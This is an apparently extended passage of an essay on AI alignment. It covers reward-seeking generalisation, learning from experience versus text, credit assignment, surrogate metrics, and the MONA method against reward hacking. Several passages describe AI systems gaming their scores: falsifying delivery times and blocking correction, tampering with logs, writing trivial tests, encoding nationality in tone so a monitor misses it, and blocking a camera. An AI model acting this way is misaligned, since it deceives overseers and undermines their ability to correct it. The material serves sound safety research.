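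If an employer reviews work every week, an employee may get a high score by fooling the employer about that week. The employer discovers the fraud a week later and changes the rule, so a good review now also requires that nothing look suspicious over the following month. An employee who can foresee being caught then has a reason to be honest. Christiano thought that developers could fix many failures of AI systems by extending the evaluation period like this, without fixing the underlying problem that the system still aims for a good review.

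Filan asked why people would choose a fix that predictably leaves them open to disaster. Christiano said that it may seem perfectly safe at the time if, for example, a system wants good reviews over the next five years and people expect to discover any serious misconduct within that period. Each extension deals with every problem seen so far, and the remaining problems would take longer or be more elaborate than anything people have observed. He worried about a failure that people could never correct, in which AI systems either deceive them permanently or take control of the reviews. But he said that whether systems would have any opportunity to do this is a complicated empirical question, and might remain one until it was too late.

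He also described a system that runs a warehouse's logistics. Information about deliveries goes back to a data centre, and months later developers use it to train the system. Suppose the system once falsifies the delivery times, and the developers find out and add the incident to the training data with a bad score. The system could learn to concentrate on making deliveries, or it could learn that if it falsifies the information again, it must prevent anyone from adding another bad score. Both lessons fit the new data, so the correction does not by itself determine which one the system learns.

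Christiano told Filan that he was unconvinced by the arguments that misaligned systems would always hide successfully. Some systems might wait for a chance to take over, but others might exploit a small weakness in the review process, or try only to get an island in the Caribbean. Researchers could learn from such failures, but they would find it hard to persuade people that a small fraud is evidence about a much larger danger, especially after developers had fixed the fraud.

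### What the two agreed on

By the end of the 2021 exchange, the two agreed that the central question was how systems generalise. Christiano wasn't sure whether they disagreed much about probabilities or were having trouble communicating. If they did disagree, he thought it was because he considered the kind of generalisation in Part I much more likely than the other did. He had often argued against more pessimistic researchers that people had at least a 25 or 50 per cent chance of getting a good generalisation, such as friendliness, if they really tried. He was also happy to argue against optimists that the chance was at most 50 or 75 per cent.

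His main comparison was with animal breeding. He thought breeding a generally helpful animal would be plausible but challenging. He doubted that systems would stay helpful no matter how capable they became. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each system stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter, then helps train the next one.

Christiano conceded that natural generalisation was critical to what would happen and that his essay had not really explored it. He also thought his story was quite likely unrealistic in several ways. Ngo conceded that rating-seeking was more plausible than narrow goals, and that developers might train systems on long real-world tasks.

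In his last long comment, Ngo reduced the disagreement to three questions. The first was what data developers will realistically be able to train on. Christiano expected data from long real-world tasks to play a significant part, because developers would need it to teach systems the most valuable work. He imagined a predictor trained to forecast one day ahead. It might at first fail to forecast 10 or 100 days ahead, but improve greatly with a moderate amount of further training.

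Ngo then asked what kinds of generalisation to expect from that data. Both men thought that a system's motives on long tasks would be related to those it learned on short ones, but they differed on whether obedience or the pursuit of high scores would carry over. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that systems would end up seeking reward, pursuing arbitrary goals, or something in between. He said the difference mattered little, because both seemed bad and people could prevent both in the same way.

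Ngo also asked how well people could tell that a system is doing the wrong thing. He hoped that years of well-funded study of deployed systems would help, but Christiano doubted that even long study would let people distinguish a system that does what they want from one that only appears to.

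## How far understanding can replace experience of the world

Ngo and Christiano disagreed about goals, but both thought that skill could carry over from quick tasks to slow ones. Other researchers doubt this because they think that skill at acting in the world comes mainly from practice, and that reading and reasoning can't make up for a lack of it.

### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, both specialists in reinforcement learning, predict that AI systems will gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in its environment and observing what happens. They think developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human text that could improve a strong system. That text also includes its writers' mistakes and lacks theorems and technologies that people haven't yet discovered.

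To illustrate the second problem, they imagine a system that learned to reason from the human thought of its day. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits five thousand years ago, God a thousand years ago, and Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. People moved beyond each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. They argue that a system that couldn't do the same would only repeat what people already believe.

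Silver and Sutton make the same argument about scores. When an expert rates a system's advice by reading it, the rating reflects what the expert expects to happen. A cook who judges a cake recipe on paper may reject an odd combination of ingredients that would have tasted good, and a system that learns from such ratings will never discover it. They therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a report of how the cake tasted from someone who baked and ate it.

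Silver and Sutton's main example of what experience adds is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the proof checker is a computer program that gives quick feedback and doesn't accept invalid proofs. AlphaProof is therefore strong evidence that trial and error helps, but only weak evidence that a system must do it in settings like hospitals or elections. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with precise rewards but did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. They expect systems that can operate computers and laboratory equipment to do so.

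Silver and Sutton want AI systems to understand the world through world models. They describe a health assistant that predicts how a user's sleep and heart rate would respond if it recommended a gym or a podcast. The assistant could compare the two without trying either. But they think a system has to keep correcting its model against what happens, because the world changes. If a pandemic closes the gyms, an assistant that stopped learning a year earlier will go on recommending them.

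Silver and Sutton point out that even a drug AI helped to design still needs real-world trials, which take time. They suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, explains their "ladder of generality", which society climbs slowly because innovation and its spread depend on people. Buying more chips doesn't speed up the climb. A system might produce an excellent plan for a vaccination campaign in a minute, but the health service would still have to hire nurses and win the trust of parents. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress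 will stop, and they say they do not know what will follow the world they describe.

Grounded rewards also raise Christiano's original worry, because most of the signals that Silver and Sutton list, such as profit, income, likes and exam results, are easy to measure. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, they suggest rewarding the system for the user's exam results. They would adjust the reward over time according to the user's satisfaction, and they expect people to correct a bad reward step by step before it does great harm, though they admit this isn't guaranteed. This correction is itself trial and error, and it can only fix faults that the user notices.

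### Why long-range planning might not pay

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that even a very intelligent system would gain little from elaborate long-range plans. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and parts of scientific research, which they call short-term work because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits. They call a strategy for a company or a country long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out.

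They compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human executive can understand and check. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that makes sense only as part of a vast tree of moves and countermoves, like a chess program's queen sacrifice. The company would have to follow this strategy on trust, possibly for years.

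Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work outside games. Weather forecasters can predict a few days ahead much better with powerful computer models than with simple rules. This advantage shrinks as they look further ahead, until assuming average weather for the season works about as well. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, so they think superior intelligence will bring the largest gains over medium time horizons.

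They support this with Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance examinations. Doctors scored 7.4 on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, and mayors 6.2. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores.

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest relative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, but he thought these data supported almost no conclusion about long-term planning. Many different cognitive abilities exist, and they correlate only modestly. Company heads also rely on extensive experience, and firms don't always choose the best person. In the same data, average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 for those with 250 or more. If running a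 larger firm requires decisions that affect more people over longer periods, this pattern fits poorly with the claim that ability matters less for such decisions.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that the argument fails if an AI system can find even one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage. Another doubted that scientists and engineers have only short-term goals. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't at all obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

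### Experience at second hand

In the discussion of the essay, someone asked how an AI system could gain a practical understanding of long-term planning if it trained only on short time scales. Christiano answered that language models train by predicting the next word, yet have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. He expected this understanding to improve even without longer training tasks.

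A model can learn about slow events without waiting for them to happen, because people have already lived through such events and written about them. A history of a vaccination programme may cover ten years of decisions, delays and results in a few hundred pages. To predict the sentence that reports how many children caught measles in the tenth year, a model needs some information about what such programmes lead to.

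Barak and Edelman estimate how much a model can learn from its training text. They suppose that an average worker reads or hears about ten pages a day, or roughly 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, the worker would need about 500,000 years to get through a model's trillion tokens of training text. (Their essay gives 5 million, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) They therefore expect training to determine many of a model's basic abilities before it starts work. Ngo's proposal can work only if something like this is true.

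The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related point about credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence led to a result seen only at the end. He noted that human long-term planning does not work by trial and error, and he thought powerful AI might not need reinforcement learning to solve this problem. Training a model to predict data might be enough if the task was hard enough, because the model might have to develop something like the methods people use to plan.

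People make many long-term plans this way. Someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage compares her income with the payments and imagines what would happen if she lost her job, without first repaying dozens of mortgages to find the best method. Her planning involves little trial and error of her own, but it relies on a great deal by other people. The bank's lending rules reflect the defaults of thousands of earlier borrowers, and her own caution may come from what happened to an uncle.

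A model that learns from text inherits the gaps in the written record. People write more about some attempts than others, and they often never learn why a plan failed.

### What understanding saves

Understanding can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has 1,000 batches of a medicine and knows that exactly one contains a contaminant, but has no idea which. If a technician tests the batches one at a time in a random order, she will need about

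(1,000 + 1) / 2 ≈ 500

tests on average. If she knows that the contaminant will still show up in a mixed sample, she can do much better. She mixes a little from each of 500 batches and tests the mixture. The result tells her which half contains the bad batch, and she divides that half in the same way. Since

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97,

ten tests are enough.

She can also save time by choosing all the mixtures in advance. She could number the batches from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, with ten digits. The first mixture would contain every batch with a 1 in the first place, the second every batch with a 1 in the second place, and so on. The ten results would then give the contaminated batch's number in binary. If a test takes a week, she could finish all ten in one week, compared with ten weeks if she waits for each result before choosing the next mixture.

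Knowledge about the batches helps further. If each test has two possible results, the average number of tests can't be lower than the entropy,

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that batch i is the contaminated one. With 1,000 equally likely batches, H is about 10. If a faulty machine makes one batch 90 per cent likely and the others share the remaining 10 per cent equally, H falls to about 1.5. With certainty about the batch, it falls to zero, and understanding has replaced testing completely.

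Many real tasks don't allow such efficient tests. A campaign cannot mix 500 letters to Bob and learn from his answer which half contains the persuasive one. It may be able to compare kinds of letter, but it must first understand which features matter to Bob to group them usefully. The calculation also assumes that the right answer is on the list. If the contamination comes from the pharmacy's water, every mixture may test positive, and dividing the batches will not reveal the cause.

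### When observation is not enough

A system can have unlimited records and still not know what its actions would do. Suppose a city records which of its 1,000 districts have a residents' association and which have little crime.

| | Low crime | High crime |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 400 | 100 |
| No association | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that associations reduce crime, so a district has an 80 per cent chance of low crime if it has an association and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. Another is that people form associations where crime is already low, so 80 per cent of low-crime districts have one and 20 per cent of high-crime districts do. Both explanations fit the table exactly, and they would still fit equally well if it covered a million districts in the same proportions.

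They disagree about what would happen if the city set up an association in every district. Let X mean that a district has an association and Y that it has low crime, and let do(X) mean that the city sets one up regardless of conditions there. Both explanations give

P(Y | X) = 0.8.

But P(Y | do(X)) is 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second. The city would have 800 low-crime districts under the first and 500 under the second.

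A small experiment could show whether associations reduce crime. The city could set up associations in 20 randomly chosen districts that lack them. On average, 16 of the 20 would then have low crime if associations reduce it, but only four would if they don't. A system that understood the problem could work out that it needed this experiment and roughly how large to make it, but it would still have to wait until the associations had had time to affect crime.

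The system might not need to run the experiment itself. Another city may have already done it and published the results, or the records may show that crime usually fell before the associations appeared. The system then has to judge whether the other city is similar enough, or whether the dates are reliable. So this example shows that the system needs something beyond the table, but that could be someone else's experiment or a well-founded assumption about causes rather than its own experience.

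### How chaos limits prediction

In other situations, an AI system may have a perfect model of the causes and still be unable to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the outcome. Barak and Edelman consider this sensitivity crucial to their argument, though they do not claim that societies are chaotic in the full mathematical sense.

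Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error e₀, and errors double every T days. After t days, the error is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/T).

If the forecast is useful only while the error is below some limit E, it stays useful for

T · log₂(E/e₀)

days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds T · log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days and the first measurement is a hundred times more precise than the forecast needs to be, the forecast lasts about 13 days. An instrument ten times better extends this to about 20 days. Extending it to a year would require measurements roughly 10⁵³ times more precise than the first.

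No amount of intelligence changes this calculation, because the limit comes from missing information about the present. But the calculation applies only to detailed predictions, which many plans don't need. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Stockholm on a particular January day three years from now, but it will almost certainly be colder than in July. A police system could not know which shop someone will rob in eight years, but it could still predict that people will file fewer reports if reporting becomes harder. Christiano's strategy of gathering money and allies first depends even less on details.

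A planner can also correct its course. A ship's captain can't forecast every gust between Lisbon and New York, but she can check her position each day and adjust. These corrections are a form of experience, and a system in a chaotic world will need them however much it understands. They also weaken Barak and Edelman's conclusion about the two firms. A chief executive makes about 520 weekly decisions in ten years, each within the range where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help. An AI system that made these decisions slightly better than a person could get well ahead without a brilliant ten-year plan.

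Its advantage would then come from short-range skill and frequent feedback. This supports Ngo's argument that skill at short tasks is useful on long ones, but only for tasks that provide informative signals along the way. If nobody can tell for ten years whether a policy is working, there is no feedback to correct it with during that time.

### What a capable agent must know

If a system can achieve many different long goals, it must already have a fairly accurate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for a simple kind of environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s will lead to state s′ does not change over time. A world model is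 a set of estimates P̂(s′ | s, a) close to these probabilities.

The agent receives goals that may have several steps, such as "collect the medicine, then go to the ward", or offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". A goal's depth is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

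Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the probabilities with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An observer can work out a probability from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent, by offering it two bets. Suppose a robot presses a button many times, and a door opens on 70 per cent of the presses. The observer gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most 40 times in 100 presses, or turn right first and have the door open more than 40 times. A competent robot will turn right. The observer then repeats the choice with higher and higher numbers in place of 40. The robot starts to turn left when the number is near 70, which reveals the probability that the door will open.

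The error falls as the agent gets better at long goals. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, the error is still at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 1,001.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error for the 90-per-cent agent at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about the event. For a system that runs a hospital, such events could include the emergencies people most want it to prepare for.

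The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. In a separate proof, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that behaves optimally for every goal it has to achieve immediately after its first action, whatever the probabilities are. The probabilities therefore can't be inferred from its behaviour, so success at one-step tasks doesn't guarantee a world model.

Developers could in principle produce a good world model without slow feedback, because the theorem depends on the number of steps, not on the delay before the score. They could train on tasks that have many steps but finish quickly. But the result would be a model of the environment where those tasks took place. A police system trained on simulated ten-minute emergencies might have an excellent model of them and no information about how a city votes after five years of rising crime.

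Richens and colleagues observe that an environment's transition probabilities often don't determine which of two simultaneous features causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this while the environment stays the same, but may need to know it when conditions change. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This is a problem for the comparison with the new hospital employee, because a slow real-world task often involves both a new goal and a new environment.

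### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that sometimes acts at random still has to know its environment if δ is less than ½. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the maximum error is

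√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n,

where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)). With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, it is about 0.08. The condition on δ is necessary for this proof because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. Each has only two alternatives, while the original proof uses goals with an enormous number of them. With these goals, the error for agents that do not act at random shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

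Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even in an extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent. The agent never knows where it is, but it must still know the probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states whether or not it can see them. It only has to choose the better bet at the start, and can then wander at random until it has visited the right state often enough. He warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

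It also changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent with such goals can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations when every state looks the same. This bears on Christiano's distinction between reported and actual crime. A system with goals about actual crime would need to know how its actions affect that crime, while a system with goals about reports would need to know about actual crime only as far as this helped it predict reports. It might help a lot in practice, because crimes lead to reports. But where reports don't match actual crime, the system could succeed with reports without knowing what was happening to crime.

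### Who did the trying

These theorems don't establish how an agent acquired its world model, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their experiment shows that an agent can acquire one without any experience of pursuing goals. They created a random environment with 20 states and five actions, recorded what happened when actions were chosen at random, and trained agents on the recordings. Agents trained on longer recordings could achieve deeper goals, and the researchers could recover more accurate world models from them. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

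So the agent did no trial and error itself, but the actions had already been tried. Random behaviour can explore 20 states thoroughly, but it would not work in medicine or government, where most random sequences of actions achieve nothing and some do harm.

The examples differ in who acts and when.

| System | Source of experience | Effect on trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Test agent of Richens and colleagues | Recordings of random actions | Done beforehand by a process without goals |
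| Language model after pretraining | Text about what people did | Done beforehand by people, with gaps in the record |
| AlphaProof | Human proofs, then its own attempts with a proof checker | Greatly increased, but cheap and quick |
| Silver and Sutton's imagined health assistant | Predictions, corrected by the user's results | Reduced, because it can reject some advice without testing it |

Silver is now testing whether a system can learn without inheriting human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia has invested in the company, and its announcement describes an ambition, not a result. Success would show that a system can acquire broad knowledge from its own experience, but it wouldn't show that a system with human knowledge also needs that much experience.

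Richens and colleagues' conclusions support both sides. An agent with an accurate world model can find good ways to pursue any well-defined goal without further interaction with the environment, which is close to what Ngo hoped for. But the agent's knowledge of how the world works limits how general it can be. Where it cannot feasibly learn a model in advance, they expect it to need some learning on the job, which can go only as fast as the environment responds.

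Some slow tasks fall into this category because nobody has done them before. A system can learn about drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades from medical records, and about how voters reacted to past reforms from history. But no AI system has run a city's police force for ten years, so there is no record of how criminals, officers and residents would adapt to it. A system could reason about such a city, perhaps well, from what it knows of people and institutions, but the first reliable evidence of its mistakes would come from actually running the police force.

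## Ways to train for results that arrive late

A system that can only find its mistakes by running a police force will find them slowly. A year allows about 525,600 successive rounds of learning on one-minute tasks, but only one on a one-year plan. Successive rounds matter because the system starts each one with what it learned in the last. Suppose it removes a tenth of its remaining error in every round. Reducing the error to about a tenth of its original size then takes 22 rounds (0.9²² ≈ 0.098), which is 22 minutes for the one-minute task and 22 years for the one-year plan.

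Running plans in parallel makes each round more informative, though each round still takes just as long. If luck affects each result, averaging over n plans shrinks its effect by a factor of √n, so 10,000 plans give an estimate 100 times more precise than a single plan does.

Companies that run websites already face this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they usually extrapolate from early signs. Developers of AI systems can do the same in several ways, each of which replaces the late result with something else.

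### One score for many steps

Even when the result arrives, it may give little information about what to change, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In the simple reinforcement learning update described earlier, an attempt that beats the average gets a positive weight. An agent on a long task may take 50 actions before it receives its only score, and all 50 then get the same weight. If it found the right document on action 12 and then made no progress until action 30, an above-average score reinforces the wasted actions as much as the useful one.

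*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer tasks make this worse, because a later mistake can make a good action end in failure. Suppose an agent gets each later step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. With 20 steps to go, a correct action leads to success 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 100 steps to go, the figure is about 0.6 per cent, so nearly all correct actions at that point are scored as failures.

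Subtracting an average score also helps less. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task and applies the result to every step. But the chance of success rises after a good search and falls after a bad one. Jiang and colleagues show that subtracting a poorly chosen average b adds noise in proportion to (b − b*)², where b* is the best value to subtract at that step. In their search tasks, the mismatch grew as they allowed more turns. A better method needs an estimate of how well the attempt is going at each step.

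### Passing a late reward backwards

Temporal-difference learning produces such an estimate. It gives each state s a value V(s), the total reward the system expects from there on, and updates it after every step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

Here r is any reward that arrives during the step, α sets how far each update moves the value, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The bracket is the difference between what the system predicted and what it predicts one step later. The system can therefore learn from changes in its own predictions before the final result arrives.

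Suppose a vaccination campaign passes through three states: trained nurses (A), full appointment books (B) and vaccinated children (C). A year without an outbreak then brings a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

| After campaign | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first campaign changes only the value of C, the state just before the reward. The second moves B's value halfway from 0 towards C's value of 0.5, and the third starts to raise A's value. If campaigns keep succeeding, all three values approach 1. A system that then tries a new way of recruiting nurses gets a useful signal as soon as the appointment books fill up. Developers can also repeat the updates over records of old campaigns, which updates the values of earlier states without running new campaigns. For Christiano's day trader,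 the market price of his holdings already serves as a value function.

In language model training, a second network called a critic often estimates these values. Jiang and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, trained more steadily than GRPO but learned more slowly, because the critic needed time to become reliable.

The values depend on what the final reward measures. If the reward is based on reported crimes, the system will learn to value states that lead to few reports. The values also depend on how the system recognises a state. If it recognises B by the number of names in the appointment book, it can get credit for reaching B by inventing names. The missing vaccinations would eventually lower B's value, but perhaps only after an outbreak a year later.

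### Early measures in place of late ones

Economists face the same delay when they study schools or job training. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a forecast of the late result. They use two sets of data. A new experiment records who received a treatment and what happened to them soon afterwards. Older records contain early and late results, but nobody needs to know who received the treatment. From the older records, the researchers estimate

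μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average late result Y among people with early measures s and background x. This forecast is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the new experiment and compare treated people with untreated ones.

The researchers tested the method on a Californian job training programme of the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters, with weights from three other places, estimated the increase at 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the programme's advantage later faded. An index based on a single quarter gave only 1.1. Eighteen months of data could therefore closely estimate the nine-year effect, although the researchers needed the nine-year results to confirm this.

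The method relies on two assumptions besides a fair comparison between treated and untreated people. The first, comparability, is that early measures relate to late results in the same way in both sets of data. The second, surrogacy, is that among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the late result. The treatment must therefore affect the late result only through the early measures.

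Surrogacy can fail when the short-term measure is reported crime. Suppose that other cities had twice as many crimes in year five as reports in year one, so μ(s) = 2s. The city from the earlier example, with 1,000 crimes and 500 reports, is considering its two programmes.

| Programme | Reports, year one | Predicted crimes, year five | Actual crimes, year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
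| Prevent crime | 450 | 900 | 900 |
| Make reporting tiresome | 440 | 880 | 1,100 |

The index ranks the harmful programme first because the count of reports does not capture how tiresome reporting emboldens criminals. Adding a first-year survey of victims as a second early measure could reveal the problem. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures for this reason. For example, clicks alone make a clickbait advertisement look effective, but time spent on the seller's website may show that nobody wanted the product. They also prove that their two sets of data cannot reveal whether the assumptions hold. Testing surrogacy requires data on treatment, early measures and late results for the same people.

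*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes can also make an index misleading, even if the early measures carry the whole effect. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time. People with plenty of it use a service more now and are also more likely to stay, so old records exaggerate the effect of extra use on staying.

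In practice, early measures often work well. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. However, the surrogate index missed 21 to 35 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. A forecast can also be a better target than an early measure alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. An index calculated after the first month gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

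The exceptions are more worrying for AI training than their rarity suggests. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook removed quality filters, notably those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos: watch time fell by 0.5 per cent at first, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Ordinary product changes may rarely produce such cases, but a system trained to raise the early measure would search for them. One expert called this "metric gaming". If activity after seven days has predicted activity after 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the early figure but stops it from predicting the late one.

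These studies mostly compare an early measure with a later measure of something equally easy to count, such as activity or revenue. They provide evidence about delay, but little about whether users were better off.

### Simulations and old plans

If a simulated year in a city takes one minute to run, developers can run 525,600 year-long rounds of training in a real year. They can also score the system on things that nobody can observe in a real city, such as the true number of crimes. But the system learns how the simulated city works, including its designers' mistakes.

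Making a simulator more accurate can lead a system to learn worse behavior if the score stays the same. Suppose the designers of a simulated city assume that victims always report half of all crimes. The only way to lower reports is then to prevent crime, so even a system scored on reports would learn to prevent it. If the designers make the simulation more realistic by letting tiresome procedures discourage victims from reporting, a system trained on the same score would learn to discourage them.

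Historical plans, such as the 10,000 examples that Christiano thought developers could collect, reflect the choices of the people who made them. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and are especially quick to end obviously bad ones. The experiments that run long contain few dramatic effects and more evidence about successes than failures, so a system trained on such records would have few examples of disasters to learn from.

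Records of old plans also contain only what institutions chose to write down. A hospital's archive may show which plans stayed within budget but not which made patients less frightened of going home. If developers use the recorded results as the score, training won't reward the results that nobody recorded.

### Judging the work before its results

Developers can also avoid the wait by having someone judge the work itself. Christiano illustrated this choice with the example of an AI system that writes software for a business. With outcome-based feedback, the developers run the code, monitor the computing resources it uses and see what users say in the first hour after its release. With process-based feedback, they read the code, have the system explain its decisions and evaluate everything on paper.

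Running the code reveals faults that someone only reading it would miss, and Christiano thought this mattered more as the programmer became more skilled than the reviewer. But scoring results also rewards software that tampers with logs, fakes users' reports or hides evidence of trouble. He made a "wild" guess of 40 per cent that such behaviour would become a significant problem if developers kept building systems in roughly the same way.

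A reviewer can score a ten-year health policy in an afternoon and consider effects nobody will measure, such as whether advice helps Bob think more clearly about his vote. But the score depends on what the reviewer can foresee. Like Silver and Sutton's cook, the reviewer may reject an unfamiliar idea that would have worked, or accept a bad plan because its explanation is convincing.

### Approval one step at a time

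Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this kind of judgement to prevent some forms of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

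where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) the total reward expected from the next state onwards. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer sets A according to how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without observing its results. An action that sets up a trick ten steps later earns nothing extra unless the overseer sees merit in it. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only foresight that makes sense to the overseer.

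In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task, and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. This raised its score on its own tests, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

In another, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality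 almost never flagged the text. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The researchers also built a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

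These results depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues also let a fixed model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval. The hidden signals about nationality returned, because they helped the fixed model make the "right" decision. A prediction market could cause the same problem if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score, because the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

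Heath replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with trained classifiers, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. His best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. He attributes this low rate to too little training, as he used at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. His pilot therefore leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can give enough guidance without allowing the cheating to return.

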